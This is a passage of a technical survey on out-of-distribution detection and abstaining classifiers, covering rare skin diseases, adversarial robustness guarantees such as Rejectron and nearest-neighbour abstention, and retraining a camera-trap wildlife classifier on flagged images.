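The two groups are "common" and "rare", and a group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its conditions. Suppose the network, given a training case of a rare disease, assigns 0.1 to the correct disease, 0.3 to the other rare diseases and 0.6 to the common ones. The first part of the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and the second is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. If training moves 0.3 from the common diseases to the wrong rare ones, the first part stays the same, but the second falls to −ln 0.7 = 0.36. The second part therefore lowers the loss when the network classifies a rare disease as rare, even if it picks the wrong rare disease.

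Summing the probabilities of the 68 rare labels matters for a disease that never appeared in training, because none of those labels is correct for it. The network might give 30 of them a probability of 0.02 each and the most likely common disease 0.15. Each rare label's probability is low, but their sum is 0.6, which is a high outlier score.

### How well the classifier recognised new diseases

The table compares several methods on the same network, which the researchers took from a model pretrained on a very large collection of ordinary photographs. Each number is averaged over five training runs. The error column gives the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%.

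| Method | AUROC | Error at the 95% setting | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence, no outliers in training | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, no outliers in training | 0.681 | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.729 | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One "abstain" label | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 68 rare labels, λ = 0 | 0.783 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 rare labels, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |
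| 68 rare labels, λ = 1 | 0.713 | 80.7% | 50.5% |

The distance method did worst, which fits its weakness with near outliers in photographs of objects. Outlier Exposure in its original form barely improved on plain confidence. Most of the gain came from giving the rare diseases their own labels, which also made the classifier more accurate on the common diseases. Guha Roy and colleagues had argued that separate labels would lead the network to learn richer features, and the higher accuracy is consistent with that.

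The second part of the loss improved results slightly further at λ = 0.1 but worsened them at higher settings. At λ = 1, the classifier was worse at detecting outliers than plain confidence, and it got about half of the common conditions wrong. A developer using this loss therefore needs validation outliers to choose λ.

Even the best method in the table would miss many rare diseases. The researchers got their best results by averaging the outlier scores of several networks with different pretraining and losses. The networks are now old, and better pretraining has since made near outliers easier to detect on other kinds of images, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a current skin classifier would do.

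### Do the examples resemble what arrives?

The outlier examples used in training may not resemble the outliers that a classifier receives in use. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that these examples "will need to be scraped or curated or downloaded", and whoever selects them can include only the kinds that come to mind or are easy to get. Shafaei and colleagues' network, for example, did much worse on outliers from other sources than on those it had trained on.

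*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* says that developers may not know in advance which outliers a network will encounter, but argues that the network learns general signs that an input is unusual from example outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the training outliers separate from the test outliers and found that what the network had learned carried over to the new ones.

The skin study supports this reply for one kind of novelty. None of the rare diseases in the test appeared in training, yet the AUROC rose from 0.721 to 0.794. But the training and test outliers came from the same clinics, similar cameras and the same range of rare skin diseases. The result is therefore good evidence that examples of some rare skin diseases help a classifier detect others, but much weaker evidence that they help with photographs from an unfamiliar camera or of something other than a skin disease.

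Guha Roy and colleagues note that their results may underestimate the classifier's performance in a clinic, because some patients there will have one of the 68 rare diseases it trained on.

The objection is weaker for poor eye photographs. Blur and darkness look much the same from one eye to the next, so photographs that doctors have already labelled ungradable represent future ones well. But a new camera could introduce a fault that no doctor has labelled, and the quality score might miss it.

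### Missed diseases and needless referrals

AUROC treats all errors alike, although their consequences for patients differ. Guha Roy and colleagues therefore also compared classifiers using a cost matrix, a table that gives each kind of mistake a penalty based on its likely clinical effect. If a classifier labels a rare disease as a common one, the patient may get the wrong treatment. If it abstains on a common disease, a clinician has to review a case the classifier might have labelled correctly.

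To see how the penalties affect the choice of threshold, suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease, about the same share as in the study's data. Suppose also that the outlier scores of patients with and without a rare disease follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves can be set to match the AUROC of plain confidence (0.721) or of the best loss (0.794).

| False-alarm rate | Common cases flagged | Rare cases missed, plain confidence | Rare cases missed, best loss |
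|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 135 | 110 |
| 30% | 240 | 76 | 52 |

The bell curves are only an approximation, but they predict an error of 69% for the best loss at the 95% setting, close to the measured 66%. With that loss, raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30% catches 58 more cases of rare disease and flags 160 more cases of common disease. The increase is worthwhile if a needless referral is less than 58/160 = 0.36 times as harmful as a missed rare disease.

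That ratio depends on the disease and the place. Missing a rare disease may do little harm if it is mild or if the treatment for the common label also works for it. A rare disease with a high risk rating justifies many more referrals. A needless referral is a small burden if a dermatologist can review the photographs online the same day, but a large one if the patient has to make the kind of journey that worried the Thai nurses. A developer who copies a threshold from one health system to another may therefore get the balance wrong even if the classifier performs equally well in both.

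### Another photograph or a specialist

If the classifier identifies poor focus or darkness within seconds, the nurse can often correct the problem while the patient is still there. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues suggested studying whether such feedback would prompt camera operators to take better photographs. Researchers have built similar programs that show patients how to fix common problems with skin photographs before sending them from their phones.

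A second photograph of an unfamiliar skin disease still shows a disease outside the classifier's labels, so the classifier should decline it too. The patient needs a clinician who can recognise other conditions or order further tests. With more cases, developers might eventually add a label for the disease, but that does not help the patient who is waiting.

A single outlier score can fail to distinguish a poor photograph from an unfamiliar disease. A dark photograph of ordinary eczema may get a high score, and so may a clear photograph of a rare disease, but only the second patient needs a specialist. A system can separate these cases by checking image quality first, asking for another photograph if the quality is poor, and computing the outlier score only on an image that passes. It should also limit the number of attempts. If three eye photographs in a row fail, the cause may be a cataract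 or another eye condition, and the patient should see a doctor.

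## Guarantees against inputs chosen by an adversary

Unlike blurred eye photographs at a clinic, spam images can change in response to a classifier. A spammer can study an image filter and then send images that it mislabels, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Some researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that hold for any input an attacker might choose.

### Small alterations

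A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, here between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes each number by 2/255, which people can barely see, the image moves by

(2/255) × √150,528 ≈ 3

Two unrelated photographs may differ by about 0.25 in a typical pixel value, so the distance between them is about 0.25 × √150,528 ≈ 97. The alteration changes the image's distance to any training photograph by at most 3, so a threshold on pixel distance will rarely detect it.

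Such a small change can still affect the label because a network combines many pixels. Suppose a feature is the sum of all the pixel values, each multiplied by 1/388 or −1/388. If the attacker raises or lowers each pixel at random, the feature typically moves by only 0.008. If every change has the same sign as its pixel's multiplier, the effects add up and the feature moves by 3, even though the image has moved no farther than before.

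Developers therefore have to measure distance in feature space, but the adversary's alteration also changes the features. It may move them far from those of all the training images, where a distance score can detect the change, or close to those of training images from the wrong class, where the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances are both low. A conformal or extreme-value threshold does not solve this problem, because it limits only false alarms.

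### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Many detectors of altered inputs have failed against attackers who knew about them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason to expect such failures. A detector is robust at distance ε for an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every alteration of size up to ε, either gives the correct label or abstains. Anyone with such a detector can use it to build a classifier that never abstains and labels the image correctly after any alteration of size up to ε/2.

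1. Run the detector on the image, which may have been altered. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it abstains, search all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any accepted image that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is correct. Similarly, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

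Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, although this detector may reject more unaltered images. Both constructions require a search that is far too slow for a real network. They are useful for checking published claims, because researchers have studied robust classification for longer and know roughly what is achievable.

He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One detector supposedly withstood alterations of up to 2.9 units on 75% of CIFAR-10 images. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against alterations of 1.45 units, when the best at the time reached 30%. The reported results for the Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues also imply 81% accuracy against changes of 10/255 per pixel value, compared with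 59% for the best classifier.

These claims could be true despite the theorem, since a very slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one. But the evidence that Tramèr cites suggests that the amount of training data limits robustness more than computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data. Most of the detectors had also been tested against only a fixed set of attacks. The mathematically certified results agreed with the theorem. A detector reached 37% at 8/255, and a classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

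Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that a two-class classifier with an abstain option can become more robust only by performing worse on unaltered inputs, however the developer chooses the region in which it abstains. Their tests on handwritten digits showed the same trade-off with more than two classes.

### Nearest neighbours with an abstention threshold

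Tramèr's attacker can alter an image in any direction, but only slightly. Abstention helps much more against an attacker who can move an image's features any distance, but only in a random direction. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, study this attacker because small changes to an image can move its features a long way. They assume that the correct label stays the same.

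A classifier that must always answer is vulnerable to this attacker, however well separated the classes are. It must assign a label to every point in feature space, so in a very large ball at least one class takes up at most half the volume. If the attacker starts from an image of that class and moves far enough in a random direction, the probability of reaching a region with another label is close to one half or higher. A developer can move the boundary to protect one class, but this exposes another.

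Balcan and colleagues' classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example if that example is within a distance τ in feature space, and otherwise abstains. An attacker who moves an input's features a long way usually moves them far from every training example, so the classifier abstains. The attack works only if the line of movement passes within τ of an example from another class.

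Suppose that τ is 1 and that such an example is 10 away. About 6.4% of random lines pass within τ of it in two dimensions, 0.5% in three, and practically none in several hundred. Every additional training example gives the attacker another chance, but the probability still shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Balcan and colleagues tested the classifier on CIFAR-10 with 512 features. In the table, "cleaned" means they removed training examples within τ of an example from another class.

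| Classifier | Wrong labels, unaltered images | Wrong labels under attack | Abstentions, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no abstention | 5.6% | 100% | none |
| Nearest neighbour, τ = 2 | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbour, τ = 2, cleaned | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Same, features learned without labels | 2.1% | 3.1% | 49.9% |

The attack succeeded on a third of images when the training set was not cleaned, although the theory predicts almost no successes in 512 dimensions. The proof requires τ to be much smaller than the distance to other classes, and some training examples evidently lay too close to another class. Removing those examples mostly solved the problem with a modest increase in abstentions, but only when the network had learned its features from labelled images.

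Abstaining near its boundary does not protect a linear classifier from this attacker, who can move the features further until the classifier no longer abstains. The nearest-neighbour classifier's protection comes from its distance threshold.

The method is efficient because it needs only a nearest-neighbour search. Balcan and colleagues also prove that it rarely abstains on ordinary inputs if a limited number of small balls, each containing enough training examples, cover most of every class. The guarantee against attackers assumes that altering an image moves its features in a random direction, which has not been proved for large networks. An attacker who could choose the direction would win by aiming at training examples of another class. The experiment altered the features directly instead of the images, so it did not test this assumption.

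### Conservative classifiers

Attackers can send entirely new inputs as well as slightly altered ones, and ordinary use can also produce new inputs. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed "conservative classifiers", which abstain on inputs that are much more common in use than they were in training. Her example is a system that learns moral judgments from people's answers to ordinary questions and might then have to judge whether to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Its training gives no assurance that it would answer that question correctly, so it should ask a person.

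Taylor assumes that the developer knows the training distribution p_train and can predict the distribution p_test of the next input. Using the classifier's answer on input x has an unknown cost c(x), and abstaining has a known cost k. The system answers with probability π(x), so its expected cost is

E_test[π(x) c(x) + (1 − π(x)) k]

The developer knows only that the average of c over the training distribution is at most 1. In the worst case, all of the cost falls on a single input, where it can be as high as 1/p_train(x). That input then contributes π(x) p_test(x) / p_train(x) to the expected cost. To keep the expected cost of the answers at or below some limit d for every possible c, the system should answer with probability

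π(x) = min(1, d × p_train(x) / p_test(x))

The worst-case total is d plus k times the probability of abstaining, and the developer chooses the d that makes this total smallest.

Suppose strange questions make up 0.1% of the training data but 10% of the questions in use, and the penalty for abstaining is 10. The best d is about 0.9, which makes the system answer every ordinary question and 0.9% of the strange ones. Its worst-case penalty is about 1.9, compared with 100 if it answered everything.

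Taylor finds it somewhat worrying that the system answers every kind of question with some probability. She also lists several conditions that real systems may not meet:

- The predictions of future inputs must be accurate. If the system wrongly expects strange questions to be extremely rare, it will answer them all, so an attacker can succeed by being unpredictable.
- The inputs must not contain irrelevant signs of newness. If each question carries a date, every new question differs from the training data, and the system will refuse almost everything.
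- The system's answers must not influence which questions come next.
- The total cost must be the sum of the costs of the separate answers.

The formula is easy to compute once both probabilities are known, but Taylor gives no method of obtaining them for photographs or text. The proposal also contains no result about networks.

Turner's *Open-Category Classification*, which cites Taylor's work, suggests a training loss that penalises the share of the input space assigned to known classes, as well as mistakes and complexity. Training on five burritos would then favour a small, simple region around them, and the classifier would label everything outside it "unknown". Tax and Duin's data sphere applies the same idea by penalising the sphere's radius.

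For a decision tree, a program can compute this share exactly by counting the inputs that reach each leaf. For a network that classifies photographs, the program cannot check every possible image, and a random sample would be almost all noise. Turner suggests measuring the volume in a compressed space that another network has learned, but offers no proof or experiment. Even a small volume would not protect against slight alterations, since an altered image can lie very close to an ordinary one.

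### Using the test inputs to decide what to refuse

No method can guarantee catching a given share of outliers without assumptions about them. The method in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) limits the number of wrong labels instead, so an outlier that the classifier labels correctly does no harm. It needs no forecast of future inputs because it collects a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to refuse.

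The attacker knows the classifier and the method, and may replace any of the test inputs with anything. The guarantee requires that one rule f determines the correct labels of all inputs, including the attacker's. This rule must belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, intervals on a line, which label the points inside them positive, have a VC dimension of 2 because they can label any two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

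The method needs the whole batch because an attacker who finds a single mistake can repeat it thousands of times, and each copy may look ordinary on its own. Suppose the correct rule labels inputs positive inside some interval and negative outside it, and the training examples are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, all negative. The classifier therefore labels everything negative. Of 509 new inputs, 500 lie at 4.5, and the other nine lie at the midpoints of the other nine gaps, one in each. All 509 are 0.5 from the nearest training point, so nearest-neighbour distance does not distinguish them. But if the correct interval includes 4.5, the classifier makes 500 mistakes.

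Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, called Rejectron, finds the suspicious group as follows.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If that share is at most ε, stop. Otherwise refuse every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.

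In the example, the algorithm finds a short interval around 4.5 that disagrees with h on 98% of the test inputs, so it refuses those inputs. After that, an interval can contain at most one of the remaining test inputs. With ε = 1%, the algorithm stops and labels the other nine.

The correct rule f agrees with h on the training examples, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, f would be a candidate in step 2 and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm rarely refuses untouched test inputs because they come from the same distribution as the training examples, which it never refuses.

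With n training examples, n test inputs and VC dimension d, both the share of wrong labels and the share of untouched inputs refused stay below

ε = √(2d log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, this is 5.9%. There is no such limit on how many of the attacker's inputs the method refuses, since it may be right to refuse them all.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on eight handwritten lower-case letters. This version trains one program to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and refuses those that clearly belong to the test set, much like Guan and Tibshirani's score. Half of the first test set consisted of ordinary letters, and the other half of one misclassified example of each letter, repeated 3,000 times with a tiny change to a single pixel. The second test set replaced the repeated mistakes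 with capital letters. With a suitable threshold, the simplified method had low error and few false refusals on both sets. A network that learned when to abstain without seeing the test inputs did well on the second set, refusing 46% and mislabelling fewer than 1%, but it refused only 24% of the first.

The guarantee does not extend to large networks. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, and when d and n are both one million, the formula gives a limit of about 650%, but an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The algorithm also requires empirical risk minimisation, which means finding the rule with the fewest errors on any set of labelled data. Ordinary network training does not guarantee finding that rule.

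The method also cannot do well if no rule in the class fits the data exactly. If the best rule is wrong on 2% of both training and test inputs, no method can guarantee that the error rate and the rate of false refusals are both below √(0.02/8) = 5%. Goldwasser and colleagues warn developers not to use refusals as a substitute for collecting data on people the training set under-represents.

### A price for each abstention

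Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's penalties, with α as the cost of an abstention. They keep Goldwasser and colleagues' assumptions about the labels and the batch of test inputs, and prove that the expected loss per test input is at most

α × (statistical distance) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

The statistical distance, or total variation distance, is half the sum over all inputs of the absolute difference between their training and test probabilities. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If each refusal counts as a loss of 0.1 and the distance is 0.3, the first term is 0.03. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the second term is 0.004, roughly the loss expected if the distribution didn't change. A similar bound holds if an attacker replaces 30% of the test inputs, so the loss is nearly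 as low as if the developer knew which inputs to refuse.

The method chooses the abstentions that minimise the worst loss under any rule that fits the training examples. In the example with 509 inputs, suppose each abstention adds 0.2 to the loss and each mistake adds 1. Abstaining on the 500 inputs at 4.5 would add 100, but labelling them risks 500 mistakes, so the method abstains on nearly all of them. Abstaining on the other nine would add 1.8, but labelling them risks only one mistake, because an interval that avoids the training points can contain only one of them. The method therefore labels all nine.

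The statistical distance can be large even when the inputs are familiar. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of huskies and Labradors has to label a batch that is 80% huskies. The statistical distance is 0.3, but the classifier has seen plenty of both breeds. Kalai and Kanade give a sharper bound for such cases. It counts only the test probability in excess of k times the training probability, and multiplies the second term by k. With k = 1.6 there is no excess, and the bound falls from 0.034 to 0.006.

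For linear regression, which predicts a number, Kalai and Kanade give an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the amount of data and the number of dimensions. For classification, they again need empirical risk minimisation, which is NP-hard even for rules as simple as "positive if the input has at least one of these properties". Developers can use an ordinary network instead, but then the guarantee no longer applies. Kalai and Kanade add that their algorithms are not robust to small changes to the input, though they may abstain on some of the changed inputs.

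### How hard the computation is

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, found that without assumptions about the training distribution, the computation is no easier if the program may only accept or reject the whole test set. If such a program accepts the set, its labels are reliable and no refusals are necessary. A rejection means it has detected a difference between training and test inputs. Klivans and colleagues repeatedly use such differences to divide the input space into regions, then refuse the regions that contain mostly test inputs.

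This equivalence shows that both tasks are hard even for halfspaces, the rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary, like the line in the tumour example. An efficient algorithm for either task would also solve the long-standing open problem of learning rules made of several "and" conditions joined by "or". The tasks are hard in the worst case, but an algorithm may still succeed on particular data.

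One way around it is to let the program request the correct labels of inputs it chooses, before it sees the test set. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that does this for halfspaces. It estimates the boundary very accurately, labels only inputs that lie clearly on one side, then rescales the remaining data and repeats. This could suit a laboratory that can test the molecules a program chooses, but a photograph the program composes may have no correct label.

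Another way is to assume that the training data have a convenient shape. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives an algorithm for halfspaces when the training inputs follow a bell curve in every direction. For any fixed error rate, its running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions, but the exponent grows as the permitted error falls. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) extends efficient refusal to rules that combine a fixed number of halfspaces, such as "inside this triangle". It allows the training data to follow any log-concave distribution, a family of single-peaked shapes that includes bell curves. Neither result covers large networks, which combine thousands of units, or photographs, which have no such simple distribution.

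### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many classifiers must respond to each input as it arrives instead of waiting for a batch. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which ordinary inputs arrive in a stream and an attacker can insert any number of others. The classifier must label each input or abstain before it sees the next one, and then learns the correct label. A wrong label on any input counts as a mistake, but abstaining counts against the classifier only on ordinary inputs.

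If the program knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, then over T inputs it can limit its mistakes to

d × ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

while abstaining on at most two ordinary inputs on average. For d = 10 and a million inputs, that is at most 480 mistakes, even if the attacker reacts to everything the program does. The program keeps track of all the rules that still fit the labels so far. It abstains if many would remain whichever label turned out to be correct, and otherwise chooses the label that leaves more of them. Each mistake therefore eliminates a fixed share of the remaining possibilities, measured in a suitable way.

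Developers rarely know that distribution. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first guarantee that doesn't require knowing it and holds for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the attacker fixes all the insertions in advance. Mistakes could grow as T^(3/4) over T inputs, or about 32,000 in a million, ignoring constants. Blanchard and colleagues reduced both mistakes and false abstentions to the order of √(dT), about 3,200 for d = 10, and proved that no method can do substantially better on both for every class. Their method also works without the correct labels of inputs on which it abstained.

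The guarantees are much weaker when the attacker adapts to the program and the distribution is unknown. For linear classifiers with p features and T inputs, the limit on mistakes contains a term of order p⁵ (ln T)⁵. With ten features and a million inputs, this term is about 5 × 10¹⁰, far more than the number of inputs, so the guarantee is useful only for vastly longer streams. A large network would have far more features, and its rules are not linear. In all of these results, the attacker chooses inputs but not their labels, so none of them covers poisoned retraining data.

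## Retraining a wildlife classifier on the images it flags

Once a person labels an input that a classifier declined, the developer can add it to the training data to teach the classifier to handle similar inputs. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, tested this approach on photographs from motion-triggered camera traps. In each round, the classifier labels the images it is confident about and flags the others. People label the flagged images, and the researchers retrain the classifier on both groups.

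The 630,544 photographs came from 60 cameras in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. They fall into 55 categories, including a few without animals, such as "fire" and "ghost" (an empty image). Baboons, warthogs and waterbuck account for more than 60% of the animal images, while only 22 images show pangolins.

Abstention had already saved people work in labelling camera-trap photographs. The classifier in *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (2017) could label 99.3% of its images as accurately as human volunteers by leaving out those it was unsure about. But abstaining does not teach a classifier about species that arrive after it is trained, such as the leopards that returned to Gorongosa on their own and the African wild dogs that conservationists reintroduced there.

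### One round, step by step

Miao and colleagues simulated two periods of data collection by splitting the photographs at random. The first group contained the 26 most common categories, and the second contained those plus 15 more. They set the other 14 categories aside as sample outliers.

1. Train a network on the first group.
2. Fine-tune it on images from the 14 extra categories, so that it gives unfamiliar images a low confidence score.
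3. Run it on the training images of the second group and flag every image that scores below a threshold.
4. Ask people to label the flagged images, and keep the network's own labels for the rest. These machine-made labels are known as pseudo-labels.
5. Retrain the network on both kinds of label, using a method that helps it learn rare categories. Recompute the pseudo-labels between stages of this training.
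6. Repeat the fine-tuning, set a new threshold and wait for the next batch of photographs.

The confidence score comes from the network's logits z₁ to z_N:

score = T × ln(e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_N/T))

where T is a constant. Suppose that T is 1 and that two images have the logits (12, 8) and (4, 0). Softmax gives the likelier label a probability of 0.98 in both cases, but the scores are 12.02 and 4.02, so a threshold of 10 flags only the second image. This score does not measure distance to the training data. It flags dark or partly hidden animals as well as new species, so the flags include ambiguous images along with outliers. The rest of the cycle would be the same with a distance score.

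The network flagged 21.3% of the second group's training images, including 75.7% of those from the 15 new categories. In the first period it had flagged 90.1% of the validation images from the 14 extra categories, but it had already trained on other images from those categories, so 75.7% is the better guide to how often it flags species that are new to it.

### Accuracy before and after

Miao and colleagues compared their method with ordinary retraining, for which people labelled every image in the second group. The second and fourth rows of the table are calculated from their results for each category, and the fourth weights each category by its number of images.

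| Accuracy | Before retraining | After, 21.3% labelled by people | After, all labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all categories | 81.2% (26) | 77.2% (41) | 75.8% (41) |
| Average over the 26 old categories | 81.2% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Average over the 15 new categories | – | 68.1% | 63.9% |
| Average over images | – | about 82% | about 88% |

The overall average fell from 81.2% to 77.2% because the 15 new categories are rarer and harder to classify. The average over the old categories rose slightly.

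The method did at least as well as full labelling when results are averaged over categories, but worse when they are averaged over images. Miao and colleagues' claim that it saves effort without sacrificing performance therefore holds only for the first average. The method was better on many rare animals, such as the common duiker (80.4% against 62.7%), but worse on the most common ones, such as the warthog (79.7% against 87.4%). The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the flags, because the fully labelled network did not use the special technique for rare categories. Without that technique and the pseudo-labels, Miao and colleagues' own system reached only 69.2%.

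A random split cannot reproduce everything that changes between two periods, so Miao and colleagues also ran the retrained network on 623,333 later photographs from the same sites. It again flagged 21.3%. It flagged 4 of the 5 images of leopards and 20 of the 24 images of wild dogs, though neither species was in its training data. These results are encouraging, but there were too few images to estimate the detection rate reliably.

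### What each flag calls for

In the study, people labelled about 23,000 flagged images from the second group, and only about 1,400 of them belonged to the 15 new categories. A reviewer therefore has to decide how to handle each flagged image.

| What the reviewer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| An animal that is not on the list | Create a label once there are enough examples |
| A listed animal in unfamiliar conditions | Add the image to its old class and collect more like it |
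| A dirty lens or a fallen camera | Repair the camera and check its earlier images |
| Nothing that anyone could identify | Discard the image, or keep it as an example of what to flag |

Schuster's dog in the snow belongs in the second row. Giving it its own label would teach the classifier that a husky in snow is a different breed from a husky on grass. The opposite error is filing a new species under an existing label, which teaches the classifier to keep misidentifying that species with confidence.

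The number of examples a new class needs depends on how distinctive it is. After retraining, the network recognised every validation image of the crested guineafowl, for which people had labelled 35 training images. It recognised only 48% of the large grey mongoose images, though people had labelled 54 for training, and several other mongooses were on the list. Some of these percentages come from very few images. Accuracy on lions, for example, was 75% with the new method and 70% with full labelling, a difference of one image in 20.

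*Active Generalized Category Discovery* (2024) reports that models do poorly at discovering new classes from unlabelled images alone and cannot correct their own errors. It concludes that people have to label at least some examples.

### Grouping the flags before anyone labels them

Flagged images often come in large batches with a single cause. Suppose waving grass in front of one camera produces 5,000 flagged images and a passing leopard produces three. A reviewer who labels 500 of these at random has a 27% chance of seeing the leopard. If a program first groups similar images, the reviewer can look at a few from each group and see both the grass and the leopard.

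Grouping the images also makes the cause easier to recognise. If all the images in a group come from one camera, that camera may be faulty, whereas a group from many cameras is more likely to show a new species. *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing images for labelling, and selects the final images in each round for diversity.

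The reviewer still has to check several images in each group, because images that are close in feature space may show different species. Miao and colleagues searched for the images most similar to a photograph of a banded mongoose, and the two closest showed slender mongooses. If a program had copied the first photograph's label to these two images, both would have entered the training data as banded mongooses.

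### Adding a class without retraining the whole model

Retraining a large network takes time, and a park may want to add the leopard today. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, defined the task of recognising known classes, marking other inputs as unknown, obtaining labels for these from people and adding the new classes step by step. Their method, called Nearest Non-Outlier, represents each class by its centroid. The score of input x for class i is proportional to

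1 − ‖W′x − W′μᵢ‖ / τ

where μᵢ is the centroid, τ is a fixed radius and W is a matrix that a program learns from the first set of classes. The matrix emphasises the differences that separate those classes and discards others. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score, and marks the input as unknown if no score is above zero. With a radius of 5, an input at distances of 3 and 8 from two centroids scores 0.4 and −0.6, so it gets the first label. At distances of 6 and 8, it is unknown.

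To add the leopard, a developer only has to compute its centroid from labelled images, much as in Lee and colleagues' later method. This is very fast, whereas learning the matrix took 15 hours for 50 classes and 22 hours for 200.

Bendale and Boult tested the method on ImageNet with 500 known and 500 unknown categories. The method was almost 74% more accurate than a centroid classifier without the unknown option. Any reasonable threshold would have produced much of this gain, since a classifier that never abstains gets every image from an unknown category wrong.

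The shortcut works only if the existing features can distinguish the new class. If the first classes differ in body shape, the matrix may discard details of the tail. Two mongoose species that differ only in their tails will then have nearly the same centroid, and more labelled examples cannot fix this while the matrix stays the same. A practical compromise is to add centroids between rounds and retrain the network when several new classes overlap with old ones.

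### Why the threshold must change too

Retraining changes the network's features and logits, so an old threshold no longer marks the same cutoff. If retraining halved all distances in feature space, for example, a classifier with the old distance threshold would accept outliers up to twice as far away in the old units. Miao and colleagues lowered their confidence threshold from 13.7 to 6.7 after retraining. They also changed the constant T from 1.5 to 0.06, so the two thresholds are on different scales.

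The calibration set also needs examples of every new class, and these cannot all be flagged images. If the classifier flags the 20% of ordinary images with the highest outlier scores and the developer calibrates on those alone, a threshold that rejects 5% of them will reject only about 1% of all ordinary images. It will also let through more outliers than the developer intended. The calibration set therefore also needs labelled images that the classifier accepted.

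### Confident mistakes

The most serious objection to the cycle is that people label only flagged images, so nobody corrects the mistakes the classifier makes confidently. Miao and colleagues' second group contained roughly 1,900 training images from new categories, and the network failed to flag about 460 of them. Each of those entered retraining with a wrong label from the old list, although recomputing the pseudo-labels may have corrected some. The network failed to flag about half of the samango monkeys, perhaps because its old categories included the similar vervet monkey.

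A random audit of accepted images can reveal such mistakes. Two wildlife experts checked 1,000 confident labels from the later photographs and found 88.6% of them correct. The network had confidently labelled about 490,000 of those photographs, so 56,000 labels were probably wrong, give or take 10,000. The auditors should be experts, because Miao and colleagues found that many of the network's apparent mistakes were really errors by the volunteers who had labelled the images.

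An audit of this size finds common mistakes but not rare ones. The network failed to flag one image of a leopard and four of wild dogs, and a random sample of 1,000 images has only about a 1% chance of including any of the five. Checking a fixed number of images for each predicted label improves the odds only if the network rarely predicts the wrong label it gave those images.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) makes the audit a permanent part of the system. People label every flagged input and a random share of the accepted ones. This share is 20% in the main experiments, so each outlier found in the audit counts five times, for itself and about four others that nobody checked. If people find 90 outliers among the flagged inputs and 2 in the audit, the system is estimated to have missed 10 of 100 outliers. The system sets its threshold so that the estimated share of missed outliers,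 plus a margin for chance, stays below a limit such as 5%. At first there are too few labelled outliers to show that a threshold meets the limit, so people have to label everything.

The earlier method in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) adjusted only the threshold. Yamada and colleagues also retrain the outlier score on the outliers that people find. In tests with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images, both methods accepted fewer than 5% of the outliers. When both started from an energy score like that of Miao and colleagues, retraining eventually raised the acceptance rate for ordinary images by more than 40%.

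The system can control how many outliers it misses because people keep supplying examples of them, and the guarantee assumes that future outliers resemble those examples. When Yamada and colleagues switched to a harder kind of outlier halfway through, the share of outliers accepted rose above 5% until the system had adapted. Their proof uses only outliers labelled since the latest retraining, because a score's performance on its own training examples overstates how well it works on new ones. The experiments used a simpler version without this restriction.

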